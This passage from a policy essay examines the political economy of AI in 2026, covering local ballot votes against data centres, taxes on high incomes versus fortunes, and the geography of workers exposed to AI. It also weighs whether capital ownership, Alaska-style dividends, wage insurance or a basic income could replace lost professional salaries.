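Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counts 42 ballot questions, all of which the industry lost. He probably leaves out Harwood, because he includes only questions specifically about data centres and Harwood's measure also covered other developments. Ten of the 42 were advisory. The median vote for the restrictive side was 77 percent, and party made little difference. Restriction won 80 percent of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Harris had won 65 percent.

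Local residents and environmental groups did most of the organising. MultiState, a firm that tracks state and local policy for companies, described residents collecting signatures to put measures on the ballot. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces part of the movement to Black environmental organisers who had been fighting for years. Miklian cites research showing that homeowners with the time to attend hearings have unusual influence over decisions about land. That influence comes from property and free time, so it wouldn't disappear if AI replaced professional work. The kind of small property owners Aristotle admired may be better placed than salaried professionals to resist the AI industry, at least over land.

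The votes were mostly not about AI taking jobs. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 3,200 Americans to explain their views. Opponents most often mentioned water, resources and the environment, while supporters' most common word was "jobs". In a Pew survey cited in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), 39 percent of Americans said data centres harm the environment and 38 percent said they raise home energy costs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reported that opposition rose by 12 points in four months, to 61 percent, while the share who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39 percent. If fear for jobs had caused the increase, views of AI itself should have worsened too.

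That fear may still have added to the anger. In a poll of 2,511 working-class voters described by The New Republic, 73 percent were concerned that AI would lead to job losses. Politicians have also raised data centres in larger races. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat, called his opponent "the face of data centers".

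### How much the local restrictions stop

Local governments had adopted 603 restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026, 534 of them that year. To see whether these worked, Miklian compared 110 projects in counties that acted within six months of a project's announcement with 788 other projects. Builders had started on 16 percent of the first group and 47 percent of the second. But most projects in the first group were new, so their builders had less time to start. Among projects of similar size announced in the same month, the gap shrinks to about 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

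The restrictions seem to have worked best where residents had not protested beforehand. Builders had started on only one of the 39 projects in counties with no recorded opposition before the restriction, but on 17 of the 71 in counties where residents had already organised. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something to organise against but can also exempt the project from new rules. In Birmingham, Alabama, for example, the council paused applications for large data centres after residents objected, but let two projects already in the permit process continue.

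Local news helps residents find out about projects in time to act. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had covered it in 60 percent of counties with at least three news outlets and in 40 percent of those with fewer. Residents had already taken action in 22 of 95 counties with coverage and 9 of 96 without it. But counties with and without coverage were about equally likely to adopt a restriction in the next five months, so coverage may bring people to meetings without changing the outcome. If AI leaves local newspapers with fewer reporters, residents will probably hear about projects later.

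Companies usually gain power over local officials by threatening to build elsewhere, but the threat gives them no such power over residents who want them to leave. A company can still go elsewhere, since 86 percent of American counties have no restriction on data centres. It could also pay residents to accept one. In the University of Virginia's survey, the median person who didn't support a local data centre said they would change their mind for a one-time tax rebate of $10,000. Paying that to everyone in a typical county would cost about $240 million, while the largest AI data centres cost tens of billions. About a fifth of these people said they would want more than $1 million, but a company needs only a majority. Survey answers about a hypothetical offer are unreliable, however, and nobody made such an offer in the November votes.

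### Taxing incomes but not fortunes

California's billionaire tax had a determined organiser, the health workers' union SEIU-UHW, but Governor Newsom, the state's leading Democrat, did not support it. In June 2026 the union offered to cut the rate from 5 percent to 2 percent. Newsom's office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Hwang reports that Newsom also endorsed Proposition 42, the ban on future wealth taxes. State lawmakers can't override the ban, so the union will need another statewide vote to remove it.

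The same voters agreed to tax high incomes. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that California had five tax questions on the ballot, and voters made permanent a higher rate on incomes above $371,000, which pays for education. Washington's voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's approved an 8.4 percent rate on income above the same level. The legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island passed new taxes on million-dollar incomes. ABC News reports that campaigns in Washington and Colorado spent far less than those for and against the billionaire tax.

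An income tax takes little from the largest fortunes, because gains on shares don't count as income until the owner sells. A surgeon who earns $500,000 pays California's higher rate every year, while a founder whose shares gain $5 billion owes nothing on the gain while holding them and can borrow against them for living expenses. As in the 1920s, the burden falls more on the affluent than on the richest. Voters in 2026 showed that they can tax the rich, but they found it easier to tax highly paid professionals and executives than billionaires.

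### Where exposed voters live

Professionals exposed to AI live mostly in places that already vote Democratic. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found that 62 of the 100 most exposed American counties voted for Harris in 2024, and that those 62 have three-quarters of the 100 counties' population. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia are in the top 15 for exposure and Nevada is last, with the other four in between. Muro and colleagues stress that this pattern reflects where educated people work and doesn't show that AI changes anyone's vote.

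Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University expects AI to cause a political revolt in what he calls the Wired Belt, the cities and suburbs where people do knowledge work. His team's study at Tufts's Digital Planet, *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, estimates that AI puts 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs at risk within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The estimate leaves out jobs that AI creates. The District of Columbia, Massachusetts, Virginia, Maryland, Washington and Colorado have the highest shares of jobs at risk, and all voted for Harris.

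*Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (Angelo, 2026) cites Chakravorti as writing that a sixth of the jobs at risk are in swing states. That is slightly less than the seven swing states' share of the American population, which is about 18 percent. Chakravorti argues that these workers will have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because they write well, understand data and "know their congressman's phone number".

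Workers whose jobs are at risk would probably be too few to decide a presidential election by themselves. In 2024 Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes combined, so 115,000 people switching sides in the right places would have changed the winner. If those states have an average share of the jobs at risk, about 800,000 of their workers hold such jobs. One in seven of them would have had to switch, all in the same direction, to change the result. The three-point shift that Knotz found among graduates who felt threatened would amount to 24,000 people. Losing a job might have a much larger effect than feeling threatened, and family members might change their votes too.

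British geography is similar. According to Focaldata's *March of AI could prompt a white-collar revolt* (2025), the five constituencies most exposed to AI are all in prosperous parts of London, such as Wimbledon and Hampstead. Focaldata expected Reform UK to win eight of the ten least exposed. Reform has little reason to campaign on AI and office jobs, because most of the people affected live where it is weakest.

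Exposed professionals may have more influence over state governments, because they are concentrated in states where their votes and money already count for a lot. The Tufts researchers found that the states with the most jobs at risk pass or propose four times as much AI legislation as those with the fewest. Federal law could stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Leading the Future, the industry's network, wants Congress to override them.

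Turchin thinks change needs both a mass movement and dissident members of the elite. In the United States, the two groups most likely to oppose the AI industry are people who object to local data centres and professionals whose work AI could replace, and they mostly live in different places. About three-quarters of the towns and counties that voted on data centres in November lean Republican, while Democratic counties contain most of the population of the counties most exposed to AI. The national pause on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 might appeal to both groups, but while it would protect local water supplies, it wouldn't make companies hire more professionals.

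## Whether ownership, transfers or redesigned work can replace the salary

If companies hire fewer professionals, those left without a salary might keep their political influence through another source of income, such as a different kind of work, a share of the country's capital, or regular government payments. "Middle class" here means people who live on professional salaries now, even if their income later comes from something else.

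A salary gives people some independence, because they can look for another employer if they anger one, and the government doesn't decide who gets paid. It also gives them some leverage over their employer. A replacement that paid as well but provided neither would keep people comfortable without helping them restrain the powerful.

### Expert work for more people

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), the economist David Autor argues that computers made doctors, lawyers and other top experts more valuable while eliminating many clerical and factory jobs. He thinks AI could do the reverse and rebuild the middle class through work, by helping people with less training make decisions that only top experts make now. His example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, as only doctors once could.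 The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary was $125,900. Autor presents a rebuilt middle class as attainable but does not forecast it.

Early experiments gave him some support. Professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time, and the weakest writers among them did about as well as the median writer without it. New customer-service agents with an AI assistant learned in three months what normally took ten.

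However, spreading expert work can lower its pay. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, tracked 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018 and found that the effect of automation depended on whether machines took over the easy tasks or the hard ones. When they took over the easy tasks, fewer people could do what was left, and pay rose. When they took over the hard tasks, more people qualified and pay fell. Two kinds of clerk show the difference:

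| Occupation | What software took over | Pay per worker | Employment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | Up 39% | Down 32% | Down 5% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking and pricing calculations | Down 13% | Up 175% | Up 139% |

Autor's proposal would make doctors and lawyers more like the inventory clerks. More people would share the work and total pay might grow, but each worker would be easier to replace and so have less leverage.

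The number of nurse practitioners tripled while their pay stayed high, so rapid growth needn't ruin a profession. But the law still requires years of training, which keeps them fairly scarce. Autor and Thompson expect AI to let nurse practitioners take on more of doctors' work, which could raise their pay and lower doctors' pay. They also expect medical associations to resist.

Workers may also come to depend on the owner of the software. In Mounk's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Autor gives the example of ride-hailing apps, which let many more people work as drivers because they no longer needed to know a city's streets. Uber drivers have no boss in the usual sense, but the company sets their fares and can remove them from the app. A nurse who could diagnose patients only with rented software would depend on its owner in a similar way.

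It is also unclear how long the nurse will be needed alongside AI. Autor and Thompson point out that teams of people and computers briefly played better chess than computers alone, until the computers improved and the people added nothing. They are highly confident that most adults will still have recognisable jobs in 2030, but less sure about 2040.

Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, makes a broader case for redesigning work in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (August 2026). According to a summary on the IWB blog, he argues that liberal democracy was popular while it delivered shared prosperity, public services and a real voice in public affairs. He wants companies to develop "pro-worker AI", which makes people's labour more valuable instead of replacing it. For example, an electrician could use sensors and records of past faults to find problems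 in a complicated power grid.

Acemoglu is less concerned with saving the salaried professional. He thinks a coalition of some graduates and the technology sector neglected the economic needs of people without degrees. A middle class rebuilt under his plan would include many more skilled tradespeople. They might have more leverage over AI companies than lawyers do, because data centres can't run without electricity.

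The plan to redesign work is weakest on how to bring it about. In a 2025 talk, Acemoglu said that economic incentives create "a small or moderate bias" towards too much automation, partly because managers like quick and predictable savings. Governments could correct this with taxes, subsidies or purchasing, but somebody would have to make them act against the wishes of companies that gain from automation. The plan therefore requires some of the political strength it is meant to restore. Autor suggests starting with healthcare, where public money already covers at least half of American spending. The government could redesign jobs there without waiting for the technology industry, but the people in those jobs would then depend on its budget.

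### How much capital a household would need

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade expected that if automated industries needed few workers, wages would fall and many people would end up as servants to a small number of rich owners. He wanted to spread property more widely, partly because owning it gives people independence. Someone with capital can defy an employer or the public authorities and live on the capital for a time.

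The American philosopher John Rawls borrowed Meade's idea of a "property-owning democracy", as Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* explains. Such a democracy would spread capital and skills from the start, through education and taxes on large incomes and inheritances. Rawls thought this would stop a small group from controlling the economy and, through it, politics. He contrasted it with a welfare state, which lets a small class own nearly all productive property and compensates everyone else afterwards.

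A household needs $2 million in capital to replace an $80,000 salary, assuming a 4 percent return after inflation. If it saved $20,000 a year at the same return, it would need about 41 years to accumulate that sum. Even the average homoploutic family described earlier owns only about $2 million. Giving that amount to each of about 130 million American households would take $260 trillion, but their total wealth in late 2025 was about $180 trillion.

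Much smaller amounts can still give people independence. With $200,000, someone used to living on $80,000 a year could go two and a half years without pay, long enough to refuse an order, join a strike or look for another job. Because the money would run out, modest property works better as a supplement to a salary than as a replacement.

Autor and Thompson propose "universal basic capital", a stake in productive assets for every person from birth. They set demanding conditions: the stakes must be large enough to matter, carry a say in how companies are run, and be protected from immediate sale to the rich.

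Existing schemes are tiny by comparison. A 2025 law gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 4 percent, that grows to about $3,200 by age 30, which would yield about $130 a year. To reach $2 million by then, the government would have to start with about $617,000 per child. Accounts for babies also would not help a 45-year-old analyst who loses a job in 2030. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings when AI takes over most work could be unable to support themselves.

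Russia shows why limits on selling matter. In 1992 the government gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising fast, and many people sold their vouchers for cash or handed them to funds that later collapsed. Within a few years a small group of businessmen, whom Russians called oligarchs, controlled much of the country's industry.

Owning shares doesn't guarantee a say either. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has more than half of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights. A citizens' fund could buy a third of the company and he could still outvote it. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* similarly objects that national funds would give households neither direct ownership of the assets nor a role in governing them, so most people would depend on modest payments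 from the fund.

### Alaska's dividend

The best-known citizens' fund is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters approved in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income. It has paid nearly every resident a dividend each year since 1982, and for decades politicians were afraid to cut the dividend. When the government asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83 percent said no.

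That protection failed when the state ran short of money. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend, cutting it to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to the payment unless lawmakers approved it. Alaskans then elected a governor who had promised a much larger dividend, but lawmakers have not restored the old formula. The fund now has over $100,000 for each resident, which would earn more than $4,000 a year at a 4 percent return. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 because most of what the state took from the fund went to public services.

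Alaska's annual dividend gives residents little independence from their government, although officials can't withhold it from a particular critic. It hasn't obviously made Alaskans tougher on the oil industry either. In 2020 they voted on higher taxes for the largest oil fields. Oil companies far outspent the measure's supporters, and 58 percent voted no. This is weak evidence against citizens' funds, since many Alaskans work in the industry and a higher oil tax would not have raised the dividend directly. But it shows that people can receive a share of an industry's wealth every year and still decline to tax that industry more.

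### Contributors and claimants

Autor's main objection to a basic income is political. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, an interview for Issues in Science and Technology, he says people see a worker as both a contributor, who pays taxes and makes things, and a claimant, who expects roads, security and civil liberties in return. If nearly everyone stopped working, they would be only claimants. The few companies that produced the income could say "we're the makers here" and ask what gave anyone else a right to it.

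Autor and Thompson add that most democracies once let only property-owning men vote, and that American lawmakers still treat jobless working-age adults harshly. They fear that a democracy in which most people don't contribute might not last long. Gardels reports in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* that Autor compares a basic income to the resource curse of unstable oil states, where money seems to come out of a hole in the ground.

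The objection is plausible for the United States, but it concerns how people see each other, which can change. Autor makes an exception for retired people, whom Americans respect because they think a pension has been earned. His own alternative doesn't fully solve the problem. He told Gardels that if everyone owned capital, everyone would be a contributor, but a baby who receives shares has contributed no more than a baby who receives a monthly payment. The advantage of shares is that nobody has to vote for the money again each year, provided the law treats them as private property, a protection Alaska's dividend lacked.

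Wage insurance might satisfy Autor better, because it pays only people who have taken a new job. An American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade covered half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, for up to two years. Autor and Thompson report that people eligible for it went back to work about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The programme paid for itself, but it would do much less for the lawyer described earlier. Half the difference between the lawyer's $150,000 salary and a new one of $60,000 would be $45,000 a year, and Autor says the programme capped payments at $5,000.

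A basic income large enough to live on would cost far more. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that profits from AI could fund one worth 11 percent of national output, without new taxes, once AI is about five or six times as productive as existing automation. In today's American economy that would be about $10,000 a person. The table compares it with other sources of income for a family of three that has lost a salary of $80,000:

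| Source of income | What the family would receive each year |
|---|---|
| Alaska's 2025 dividend | $3,000 |
| An equal share of all American company stock, at a 4% return | About $25,000 |
| A basic income worth 11% of national output | About $30,000 |
| Capital of $2 million, at a 4% return | $80,000 |

The second row assumes that the government divides about $70 trillion of shares equally among all Americans, which is far more radical than any proposal described here. Even then, the shares would have to more than triple in value to replace the salary. AI might make them that valuable, but until it does, neither dividing up the stock market nor a basic income could restore former professionals' standard of living.

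### Who could take the payment away

A basic income would free people from employers but make them depend on the government. Rosenfeld's research on professionals who worked for autocratic governments suggests that such dependence can make people less willing to support democracy. But while a government can dismiss one state-employed doctor for criticizing it, to take a universal payment away from its critics it would have to cut everyone's income or change the law to exclude them. Courts and elections make both harder, so a basic income gives individuals more independence in a working democracy than in a country that is already losing its democracy.

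Recipients' independence also depends on who agreed to the payment and why. In Saint-Paul's model, owners grant a basic income because it brings them customers, and could end it once they no longer needed those customers. Noema warns that people who receive a basic income only after inequality has become extreme would have little bargaining power to keep it adequate. A government could more easily write strong protections into law if it introduced the payment while most voters still had jobs and employers still needed them.

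### Whether money can replace a job

In a November 2026 paper, Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India. He asked those with jobs whether they would quit in exchange for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 percent of their salary and rising in steps to 120 percent. About three-quarters said they would quit for their full salary, while a fifth would refuse even 120 percent. High and low earners were about equally likely to refuse. The Indian sample, mostly urban graduates, raised the average, with 29 percent refusing compared with 16 to 18 percent in the other three countries.

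Most people would take a guaranteed income if it matched their pay, so these answers support the idea more than the refusals alone do. But no basic income in the table above comes close to a professional's pay. The offers were also hypothetical, and they involved choosing to leave a job rather than losing one.

Jacobs also asked what people valued about their work. About a quarter cared most about pay and benefits, and the rest cared more about purpose, company or status. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, especially if they valued their work for reasons other than money. In the British sample, they were also more likely to call the political and economic system rigged.

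If people who actually lose their jobs react the same way, the very rich may not be able to placate many professionals with a basic income, because they would still resent losing work they valued. But the survey can't show what caused these opinions. It also gives some reason to doubt this prediction, because people who expected AI to replace their own job were less negative about its political effects, perhaps because many of them also expected it to be good for their industry.

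Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* proposes that governments steer AI towards better jobs and create new ones where AI eliminates them. It rejects basic income, basic capital and Alaska-style dividends as models for the AI era. Its approach would suit people who value work for more than the pay, but a government could also abolish the jobs it creates.

### Time for politics

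Supporters of a basic income reply that it would make people better citizens. Carole Pateman argued in 2004 that it would give everyone the independence that democratic citizenship requires, and Karl Widerquist, in a 2013 book, called such independence "the power to say no". Ancient Athens offers some support, since it paid citizens to sit on juries and later to attend the assembly, and Aristotle complained that this gave the poor enough leisure to rule. But Athens paid people for taking part in politics, which a basic income would not require.

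Modern evidence is less encouraging. David Broockman and colleagues (2024) found that giving 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years in an experiment had hardly any effect on their political participation. Randall Akee and colleagues (2020) studied a Cherokee community in North Carolina that shares its casino profits equally among members. The payments did not change how often parents voted, but children from poorer families who grew up with the money voted more as adults. Former professionals may behave differently, since most already vote and know how to write to a newspaper or run a meeting. In Jacobs's survey, 57 percent of those who worked mainly for a sense of purpose said they would spend their time volunteering or caring for others, but those activities do not necessarily involve opposing the very rich.

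A secure income might do more for strikes than for voting. In the earlier insurance example, the assessors had only a third of their potential leverage, because their savings ran out before the company could replace them. A basic income that covered their living costs would give them the rest. Once AI could take over all the work within two days, the same income would add no leverage, because the company could replace them long before their savings ran out.
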